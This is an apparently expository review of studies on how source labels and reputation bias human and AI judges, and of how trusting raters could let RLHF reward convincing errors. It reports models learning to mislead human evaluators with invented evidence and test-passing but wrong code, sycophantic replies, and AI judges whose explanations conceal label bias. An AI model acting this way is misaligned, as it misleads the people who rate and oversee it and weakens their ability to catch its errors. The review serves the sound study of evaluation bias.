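The label changed the score by 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with blind scoring, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, which is the pattern most likely to produce false acceptance, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for selections labelled as another model's.

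The effect was smaller for full research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility.

Chae and colleagues criticise the blog-post experiment for using real model names, which mix the effects of self-preference and reputation. Their results show that self-preference can occur without reputation, but they can't show how much reputation adds. Gemini's votes in the blog-post experiment are still the best evidence for an effect of reputation. Gemini voted for its own posts less often once they had its name on them, which self-preference can't explain.

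Two medical studies compared blind and unblinded judging, with different results. Kothari and Gupta (2025), in *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs*, asked GPT-4o to choose between answers from GPT-4 and answers from small models trained for the task. When GPT-4o judged blind, it gave GPT-4 only a few more wins than Claude Sonnet did. When the prompt revealed which answer was GPT-4's, the competing small model's win rate fell by 13 points. Kothari and Gupta interpret this as a model favouring its own work. But they never told Claude which answer was GPT-4's, so they can't rule out that GPT-4's reputation would sway any judge. They also used only 100 test questions, based on synthetic patient records.

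The other study found no such increase. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. When the models didn't know who wrote the answers, a model placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Revealing the names of the models that wrote the answers, on 200 of the questions, reduced this preference by 0.09 positions.

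The blind self-preference almost disappeared in the story experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that full answers reflect a model's ideas about what a good answer contains, and the model applies the same ideas as a judge. The small change after unblinding doesn't rule out an effect of reputation. If the names had led every judge to rank one famous model two places higher, the measure of self-preference would barely have changed, because that model's own judge and the outside judges would have shifted by the same amount.

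### Experts, people and AIs

Other experiments label texts by type of author. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between two answers to a factual question or between two short stories, with 100 pairs of each kind. The experimenters attached a label to each text, such as "written by a human author", and then swapped the two labels.

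They report that judges rank the labels in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the second "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 18 points. Swapping "human" and "language model" produced shifts of 4 to 6 points on factual answers and 16 to 22 on stories.

Parts of this ranking are uncertain. Only GPT-4o saw the "expert" label, and only on factual answers against "unknown", so "expert" was never compared directly with "human". The preference for "language model" over "unknown" depends on four net changes, each of four or five pairs in 100. Changes that small could easily be chance, although all four went in the same direction. Date labels had the largest effect. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labelled as from 2025 and the other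 as from 1950, and 42% when the labels were swapped. A date could be a sensible clue for an answer that depends on recent knowledge.

Labels can also sway a choice between two AI texts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five judges compared two summaries by the same model, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of traditional machine learning. Showing these labels moved between 29% and 51% of a judge's total probability towards the summary with the favoured label. One method of prompting judges to reason step by step increased the shift for every judge, to as much as 71%, so asking for more reasoning isn't a reliable protection.

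In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested how statements about AI use affect the ratings AI reviewers give to papers. They changed only these statements in 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to disclose how they used AI. Six AI reviewers wrote 23,652 reviews. Statements that an AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change ratings compared with a statement that no AI had been used. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered ratings from three of the six reviewers. Gemini 4 Argon's ratings fell by 0.48 points on a 10-point scale when it gave only a rating and by 0.32 when it wrote a review first. All six reviewers gave lower ratings to papers with a statement that an AI had done everything.

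Some of this may be reasonable caution, since an AI agent could make mistakes that a reviewer can't see in the finished paper. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence more closely, not to lower the rating because of the statement alone.

Small penalties can change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and had one accepted paper at a time disclose the use of an agent. Where the penalty was statistically significant, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the disclosure than in a second review without it. For Jev, one of the reviewers, the difference was 13 points when the conference used Jev's most likely rating, which has only six levels. It rose to 77 points when the conference used a finer rating, averaged over Jev's probabilities,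 because many papers then sat just above the cut-off. A finer score can therefore preserve more of a rater's bias as well as more of what the rater noticed.

### Are models swayed more than people?

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, a study first posted in October 2025, gave people and models the same task. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 styles. For 30 of the styles, they paired the English translation with a version by GPT-4 and asked 556 people and 13 models which passage matched the style better. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped. This is how often they chose GPT-4's version:

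| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two passages were equally good, people would choose the one with the human label about 57% of the time and the models about 67%. All 13 models showed a larger effect than the average for people.

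Queneau's fame doesn't seem to explain the result, since the models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The result also doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to GPT-4's writing. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and swapping the labels still moved their choices by 25.8 points.

Nahar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the fallacy study, where a human label made people much more lenient towards bad arguments but had little effect on three models. The models' ratings did vary slightly but significantly with the label overall, although no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a third experiment, in which people and model judges both trusted identical content more when its label named a human author.

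Several differences between the literary and fallacy studies could explain why their results disagree. The fallacy judges rated one comment at a time, while the literary judges chose between two passages with opposite labels, so a bonus for the human and a penalty for the AI both pushed the choice the same way. In the blog-post experiment, labels also changed votes much more than they changed scores. Literary style is more a matter of taste than logic is, and *The Silent Judge* found that human and AI labels had larger effects on stories than on factual answers. Finally, the fallacy study used newer models than most of those in the literary study, where the most biased judge was the old GPT-3.5 Turbo.

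People in the fallacy study may also have been lenient because they hurried when they trusted the author. The models rated each comment in a separate conversation and had no long questionnaire to hurry through. To find out which of these differences matters, an experimenter would need to give the same people and models both tasks in both formats.

One literary exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter. GPT-4's version used the forbidden "e" nine times, a flaw that anyone could check. Models chose this version in 11 of 38 runs when its label correctly named an AI and in 23 of 36 when its label named a human. People chose it 12 times out of 31 with the AI label and 6 times out of 33 with the human label. These results only suggest that the trusted label increased false acceptance by models and not by people, because the drop among people could be chance and the model runs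 include repeats by the same 13 models. A likely reason for the difference is that people can easily see a forbidden letter, while language models process text in chunks of several letters and often struggle with spelling. The label had more influence on the judges that were worse at checking, as in the weighted-average formula.

### The reasons judges give

Model judges often write a short explanation of their choice, but these explanations may not reveal label bias to a developer who reads them. In *The Silent Judge*, no explanation mentioned the label, even in the pairs where swapping the labels changed the choice. Swapping the labels didn't change the choice in most pairs, which accounts for some of the omissions.

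*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, again found that explanations almost never mentioned whether the author was a human or an AI. The rate was 0% to 2%, even for Gemma-3-27B, whose choices between stories shifted by 45 points when the labels were swapped. Other labels came up more often. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and the author's ethnicity in 46%, although ethnicity had almost no effect on its choices. Whether an explanation mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to whether the label affected the decision.

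Haverals and Martin found that the models' explanations also changed to fit the label. They compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model judged the same two passages under correct and swapped labels. The choice changed in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the style, the argument switched to favour the other passage about 30% of the time. When both discussed clarity, it switched 9% of the time. In one exercise, models praised the translation's phonetic Cockney spelling as authentic under the human label, but under the AI label one of them called it "nearly incomprehensible". The models wrote their explanations after choosing, and these resemble the explanations of the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, who blamed the lecturer's accent for a dislike that his manner had caused.

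## Whether the bias can compound across training

Developers often collect new ratings for each version of a model. If raters trust each version more than the last, their bias could grow too. Raters who trust a model check its answers less, so well-written wrong answers win more comparisons, and training makes the model produce more of them. Because these raters notice few of the errors, they may conclude that the new version is more reliable than the last and check it even less.

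There is some evidence for every step of this loop, but it is much stronger for some steps than for others, and several factors work against compounding.

### A worked example

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a rater compares polished but wrong answers with plain but correct ones. When the rater checks the facts, the wrong answer wins 10% of the time, because the rater may still like other things about it. When the rater doesn't check, it wins 60% of the time, because it reads better. If the rater checks a share $c$ of the comparisons, the wrong answer's overall win rate is

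$$0.1c + 0.6(1-c) = 0.6 - 0.5c$$

At $c = 0.2$ this is half. Training rewards polished errors if the rater checks less than that and discourages them if the rater checks more.

The size of the change depends on how strongly the developer trains the model on the ratings. In the idealised version of RLHF that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward score and $\beta$ is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reward model has learned the win rates exactly, training multiplies the odds of a polished error by its ratio of wins to losses.

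Suppose that 20% of the model's answers are wrong at first, that all the wrong ones are polished, and that every check exposes the error:

| Share checked | Polished error wins | Answers in which the rater sees an error | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 50% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 55% | 2% | 23% |

The rater who checks 10% of the answers sees errors in 2% of all the answers, and may conclude that the model is 98% reliable when it is 80% reliable. If this rater then checks 5% of the next version's answers, they will see errors in about 1.2% of all its answers. The model therefore looks better even though it has got worse, and another round of training raises its share of wrong answers to 29%. Stronger training would speed this up. With $\beta = 5$, the first round alone would have raised the share from 20% to 41%.

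The loop depends on raters counting unchecked answers as correct. This rater found errors in 2% of all answers but in 20% of the answers they checked, and 20% is the right estimate of the model's error rate. A rater who kept track of how few answers they had checked would recognize this, but the mistake seems easy to make when nobody keeps a tally.

Even then, the errors need not grow without limit. A rater who checks half of the answers will drive errors down and, with good reason, trust the model more. If that trust leads them to check fewer than 20% of them, errors will start to rise again. Errors will fall if the rater notices and goes back to checking. The error rate could therefore hover around a moderate level.

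### Does trust reduce checking?

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. Each person described three tasks they had done with AI, which gave 936 usable examples. They said they had thought critically in 555 of these (59%). They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own. The analysis accounted for the type of task and each person's age, gender, occupation, general trust in AI and general tendency to reflect on their work.

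By critical thinking, some people meant carefully planning their request or rewriting it. But checking was a large part of it, and 114 of the 319 described comparing the AI's output with outside sources. Only 23 described looking up the sources the AI had cited.

The survey can't show that confidence caused people to think less. People may be confident in an AI on easy tasks, where there is little to think about and the AI is reliable. Or thinking less may keep their confidence high, since people who don't check an AI's work won't discover its mistakes. The loop requires influence in both directions, but a survey taken once can't separate them. The answers also depend on people's memory of how hard they thought.

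Two of the experiments described earlier offer some support for a causal effect. In one, people spent about six seconds less on each comment when its label named a human as the main author. In the other, people who had read an exaggerated description of their chatbot copied more of its wording. But neither experiment measured checking directly or followed people long enough to see whether their trust kept growing.

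### Assertive wording and hidden errors

Raters can also form an expectation from the answer itself, by treating confident writing as a sign of competence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this on 1,500 answers from five models. A hidden instruction told the model to write in a particular way, for example authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. Paid raters then looked for factual errors, with instructions to use Google or Wikipedia. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates:

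| Style of answer | Factual errors reported by raters | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The raters got the order backwards, reporting the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' figures are rough, since they come from about 60 answers in each style, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But the raters missed so many errors in the assertive answers that small samples are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

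In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues found signs of a halo effect. They sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. The raters rightly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though an answer about the wrong topic can be accurate. The researchers suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression, which then affects their other judgments.

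Factual errors also had little influence on the overall scores that other raters gave, while refusals to answer lowered scores much more. Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality (0.68). This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, because better answers may naturally sound more assertive. But if factual errors lower scores only slightly and a confident tone raises them, a confident answer with an error can easily outscore a correct answer that sounds less confident.

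The evidence that training makes models more assertive is much weaker. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. Command 52B's developer had fine-tuned it on preference scores without the full RLHF process. But the two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data, so RLHF may not be the reason. All of these models were far weaker than current ones, so the error rates are a poor guide to how many mistakes raters would miss today.

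### Training can make errors harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that training on ratings produces more convincing errors. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

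They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. This is how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only problems that the model got wrong both times:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
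| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made people approve of the models' answers more often overall but barely made the answers more accurate. Developers who looked only at the ratings would have thought the models had improved.

The judges didn't know which version had written an answer, so trust in a named model can't explain why they accepted more errors from the trained one. They also checked both versions about equally hard, using the full three minutes on the questions either way and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). After training, the model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Its programs were also harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote.

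False acceptance can rise with training even if raters' opinion of the model stays the same. If raters also start to trust the model more and check it less, the two effects could add up, but Wen and colleagues did not test this. They also set short time limits, and raters with more time might have caught more of the errors. Their models had only seven billion parameters, and their reward for programs was designed to miss some errors.

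Whether training amplifies a bias depends on whether the reward model favours it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports a test of public reward models on questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement got the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. When the experimenters had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions but less common on the others.

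A rare error also spreads slowly. In the worked example, a 55% win rate raised a 20% error rate by more than three percentage points, but it would raise a 1% error rate by only about 0.2 points. Over many rounds even a rare error could become common, but developers would have more time to notice it.

### Flattering answers and trust

The loop also requires that highly rated answers make people trust the model more. Sycophantic advice, which tells people that they were right, may do this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied its effects in two experiments with about 800 people each. In the first, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be wrong, then read an AI reply that either sided with them or did not. In the second, participants chatted with an AI for eight rounds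 about a conflict from their own lives.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than the others. Their trust in the sycophantic AI's performance, measured by whether they thought it dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, was also 6% higher in the first experiment and 8% higher in the second. They were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. So sycophancy raised both people's ratings of the answer and the expectations they would bring to the next one.

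The comparison probably overstates how much flattery helps. In the live chats, the other AI was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have disliked this AI for being harsh, and without a balanced AI for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery. The experiments also measured trust only once, straight after the advice, and didn't test whether people who trusted the AI more would check its next answer less.

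Cheng and colleagues argue that training on such ratings would favour sycophancy, but they did not train a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that the risk is greatest when people rate answers to their own questions, as they do with a thumbs-up button. Someone who asks a question based on a misconception usually believes it, so they will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. An independent rater is less likely to share the misconception.

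### A bias that passes from people to an AI and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested several steps of such a loop in one experiment. They showed 50 people grids of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the grids were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers classified 65% of the grids as more sad.

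Another 50 people then judged new grids, saw the classifier's answer to each one, and could change their own. Before working with the classifier, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they answered "more sad" 56.3% of the time before seeing its answer to the same grid. This share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. When people took the classifier's place, the bias did not grow.

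People's beliefs about the source affected how readily they gave way. The experimenters sometimes labelled the classifier's answers as a person's, or a person's answers as an AI's. This is how often people changed their answer when the source disagreed with them:

| Real source | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Human | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The AI label doubled or nearly tripled the rate, regardless of who actually gave the answer. In most of the writing experiments, the human label helped instead. People may expect a machine to be better than a person at averaging twelve faces in half a second, but not at judging an argument or telling a story.

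Glickman and Sharot also investigated why the classifier exaggerated the bias. When they trained it on correct answers but changed 3% of them to "more sad", its bias was 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same small lean towards "more sad", it gave that answer every time. If nothing in a picture helps to predict the answer, the best guess is always the slightly more common one. Reward models predict how strongly raters prefer an answer instead of guessing the winner, so they wouldn't necessarily exaggerate a bias in this way. But training a model strongly against their scores could still turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. A bias that raters share may therefore do the most damage on answers that are hard to judge, where ratings are noisy.

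Working with an AI can also improve people's judgments. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with a biased one increased their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to people's starting points, the two algorithms had about equal influence, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Similarly, raters who work with a good model might become better raters.

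This study comes closest to testing the whole loop, but it stops after one pass. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the answers of the people it had biased. They also studied a tendency to see sadness in faces, not a belief that the AI was competent. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after a single training run, and their judges couldn't come to trust the new version more because they didn't know which version they were reading. None of these studies measured trust, checking and errors over successive rounds of training, so they show that parts of the loop can happen but not that the bias compounds.

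The size of each effect matters, not only its direction. If every round added half as much bias as the round before, the total would stay below twice the first round's bias. If each round added at least as much as the one before, the bias would grow without limit. Combining a survey of office workers with experiments on faces and flattery can't show how much each round adds. A direct test would require training a model over several rounds on ratings from the same people, planting known errors in every round, and keeping a second group of raters who never learn that the model has been updated.

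### What could stop the loop

Raters' general admiration for a model mostly cancels out when they compare two of its answers, but this doesn't prevent the loop in the worked example. A rater who skips a check helps the wrong answer, because the check would have exposed its mistake.

Raters may also lose trust when they see a model fail. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, cite earlier work in which people abandoned systems they saw as flawed, even when the systems would still have improved their results. In the first of their three experiments, 107 people reviewed a system that looked for human faces in photographs. It was right 80% of the time throughout, but people thought it was less accurate in the last round than in the first. This belief was more common among people who had to correct its mistakes by drawing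 or deleting boxes than among those who only marked its answers right or wrong.

According to the abstract, giving this kind of feedback also lowered trust, but the difference in this experiment was not statistically significant. The other two experiments found no effect of feedback on trust either. In those experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a system that sorted passages into history and computer science and highlighted the words behind each decision. Some participants also chose the words they thought were most relevant, which is partly a matter of opinion. A 2020 study by the same researchers provides clearer evidence of a drop in trust.

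This system was also right 80% of the time throughout, but people thought it became more accurate. Missed mistakes can't fully explain this, because the analysis included only people who had correctly identified at least 75% of them. Some people may have been correcting an initial estimate below 80%. Still, the contrast with the first experiment suggests that seeing errors doesn't always lower trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think that people lose trust when mistakes look obvious, and become more accepting when there is room for opinion and the system shows its reasons. This explanation is uncertain because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether they used pictures or text. If it is right, visible failures will protect raters better when they check simple facts than when they judge a long argument.

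Training on ratings may also weaken this protection, because it penalizes only the errors that raters notice. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's wrong programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. A model could therefore stop making the errors that would have warned its raters but keep making others.

Rewarding answers for passing an objective test breaks the loop more reliably, because a rater's opinion of the model doesn't affect whether a program runs or a proof checker accepts a proof. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on the true correctness of each answer, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

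However, the test has to cover what matters. The reward for passing two simple tests was also objective, but it produced programs that fooled people. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program, but it passed every test the human judge wrote. For many requests to language models, such as legal advice or a research plan, there may be no complete test, so developers still have to rely on raters' judgment.

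## Hiding which model produced an answer

When no objective test can settle whether an answer is good, a developer can still hide which model wrote it, so that the model's reputation doesn't affect the rating. Experiments in peer review and medicine suggest that people often reach different verdicts when they can't see a name, though the size of the effect varies widely. Hiding the name helps less if raters recognise a model by its style, or if every answer comes from one model and the raters think highly of AI in general.

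### A blinding procedure

Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had five language models rank one another's answers without knowing which model had written them. Steps 2 to 5 below broadly follow Khan's method:

1. Someone other than the raters collects the answers, giving every model the same prompts.
2. The developer removes model names and anything else that reveals the source, such as file names, timestamps and sentences in which a model introduces itself.
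3. The developer makes the formatting uniform. Khan asked for concise answers in plain text from the start.
4. Each answer gets a neutral label, such as "Answer 1", and each rater sees the answers in a different random order.
5. The developer keeps the key that matches labels to models in a separate file, and opens it only when all the ratings are final.
6. After their last rating, raters guess which model wrote each answer and give a reason. The developer reports how often they were right and how often they would have been right by chance.

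Skipping the first step can undo the others. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how closely answers from ten models matched experts' reference answers, without seeing which model had written each one. But the participants had collected the answers themselves by putting 62 questions to each model on its own website. They may have remembered some of the 620 answers or, as frequent users of language models, known the models' styles. They rated Claude and Gemini much closer to the reference answers than the other eight models. That may reflect a real difference in quality, but the published method includes no guessing test to show how well the blinding worked.

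In a guessing test with two models, random guesses are right half the time. If raters get 110 out of 200 independent guesses right, that could easily be luck, but 130 would be strong evidence that they can tell the models apart. They may do so by recognising each model's style, or by crediting the model they think is better with the better answers, which will often be right if that model deserves its reputation. Asking raters for their reasons helps to show which they are doing. Wrong guesses matter too, because a rater who mistakes an obscure model's answer for a famous model's may be just as lenient as if the guess were right.

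Showing raters only plain text also keeps them from rewarding a model for using headings and lists well, which matters to some users. Having another model rewrite the answers is riskier, since it could add or remove mistakes. A developer could instead ask one group to rate the accuracy of the plain text and another to rate the presentation of the original.

### Peer review with and without authors' names

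Scientists who review papers for journals and conferences have a similar job to raters. They judge long technical work that they can't check completely, and they often know the authors' reputations.

In the experiment that Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) describe in *Nobel and novice*, a finance journal sent the same manuscript to all its reviewers. It had two authors at the same university. One was Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, and the other was Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. The main analysis covers 313 reviewers who had agreed to review the paper before they saw any author's name. The manuscript then showed them one name or none:

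| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether a trusted name raised acceptance or a distrusted one lowered it. In this study both happened, and the famous name had the larger effect. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether its figures and tables were appropriate, which suggests a halo effect.

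The experiment used only one paper, and reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject it. A name probably has less influence on a paper that is obviously good or bad. We also don't know what verdict the paper deserved, so the experiment can't show which group judged it most accurately.

The author's name also affected who agreed to review. Among researchers who replied to the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the author was Inoua when they accepted judged the paper less harshly than those who found out later, and no longer differed significantly from blind reviewers. Similar self-selection could affect feedback in a chat app, where people choose which model to use and therefore which to rate.

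In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested how authors' names and institutions affected reviews of 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. They assigned four reviewers to each paper, two who could see the names and institutions and two who couldn't. After adjusting for the blind reviewers' opinion of the same paper, they estimated that a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. For a paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a positive review, a famous author would raise that chance to about 35% and a top company to about 41%.

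These estimates may be too high. Scores from two blind reviewers of the same paper correlated only weakly (0.38), so they are a rough measure of its quality. If papers from top companies really are better, the blind scores would capture only part of the difference, and the rest would look like favouritism. Reviewers could also request papers, and those who saw names were more likely to request papers from top institutions. However, the names appeared only on the reviewing website, not on the papers, which may have weakened their effect.

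Earlier experiments that Tomkins and colleagues discuss had mixed results. Okike and colleagues invented a study and sent it to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. The reviewers were significantly more favourable when they could see that the supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. But when Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 economics papers to blind or open review, authors at the top and bottom institutions fared about the same under either kind of review. Authors at mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were, which a simple preference for prestige doesn't explain.

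Hiding names could also deprive reviewers of useful information. Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, using reviews of 530 conference submissions. Ratings from reviewers who saw the authors' names and from those who didn't were about equally good at predicting eventual publication and judges' ratings of the posters. Neither set predicted the quality of the talks. Seeing names therefore doesn't seem to have made reviewers noticeably better judges. Male first authors received slightly higher ratings under both systems, and the difference was larger when reviewers couldn't see names.

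Blinding can make reviewers disagree more, according to Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022). That isn't necessarily bad, because reviewers who all defer to a famous name will agree whether or not the paper is good. A developer who chooses the rating procedure with the highest agreement between raters might therefore choose the more biased one.

### Medical assessors who know the treatment

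In a clinical trial, the person most like a rater is the outcome assessor, who decides whether a patient's treatment has worked. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others didn't. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

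Both kinds of assessor judged the same patients, apart from a minority in some trials. These are the numbers of treatment failures they reported:

| Patients | Blind assessors | Assessors who knew the treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the experimental treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Control group | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

If the blind assessors were right, those who knew the treatment overlooked failures in both groups, but especially among patients given the experimental treatment. This resembles raters accepting a respected model's mistakes. On average, knowing the treatment made the odds ratio, a standard measure of a treatment's effect, 36% more favourable (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

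In a typical trial, blind and informed assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying only 3% of patients would have removed this bias. A developer who found that blind and informed raters usually agreed would therefore still need to check whether their disagreements favoured one model.

The effect varied widely between trials, and each trial had at least one other feature that might have affected the comparison. For example, one assessor might examine the patient while the other looked at photographs. Assessors may also have hoped that a new treatment would work, which is different from expecting it to.

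A much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found no average effect. Across 1,153 trials, it compared those with blinding to those without. For outcomes that relied on an assessor's judgement, the ratio between their results was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference and a lower number means that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit.

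The two studies can both be right about what they measured. Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials, which may also have differed in their patients, treatments and methods, and this could have hidden an effect of blinding. They recommend repeating the study and continuing to use blinding in the meantime. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patient gives better evidence of how knowing the treatment affects an assessor. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 review, also treats comparisons within trials as more reliable than comparisons between them. It concludes that unblinded assessors probably overestimate the benefits of treatment.

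### Leaderboards that reveal names after the vote

Chatbot Arena names the two models only after a visitor has voted, so their reputations can't influence the vote unless the answers reveal which models wrote them. A voter could ask each model who made it, so the site needs to discard votes from conversations in which a model identifies itself.

People who vote often could learn to recognise the models' styles, because they see the models' names after each vote. Revealing the names only at the end of a session would slow this down, but it might make voting less fun.

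There is some evidence that people stand by a blind judgement after learning whose work they judged. At the conference that Tomkins and colleagues studied, all reviewers could see the authors' names during the final discussion. Reviewers who had scored the papers blind then made 41 changes to their scores, while those who had known the names from the start made 32. That difference could easily be due to chance.

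If people choose which named models to vote on, they may also ask them different questions, so comparing those votes with a site's anonymous votes wouldn't show how much hiding names helps. A better experiment would show the same pairs of answers to three groups, one without names, one with the correct names and one with the names swapped. Haverals and Martin did this with human and AI authors, but swapping two AI companies' names could have a larger or smaller effect than they found.

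Blinding also does not remove biases unrelated to reputation. Daynauth and Mars (2024), in *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences*, hid the models' names from raters so that opinions about a model's abilities or popularity would not affect the results. Models that gave longer answers still tended to win. Raters may have been biased towards length, or the longer answers may have been better.

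### Recognising a model by its style

Software can accurately identify a model from its writing. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish between answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Differences between the models' answers persisted even after another model rewrote them, so removing headings and bullet points is unlikely to remove every clue.

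Raters may not be able to do the same. The classifier had learned from many answers with known sources, and it could use small differences in word frequency that a person might not notice. There is a similar gap in peer review. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, but also report that reviewers' own guesses are often wrong. In another study they describe, researchers resubmitted 12 published papers under invented names to the journals that had already printed them. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed.

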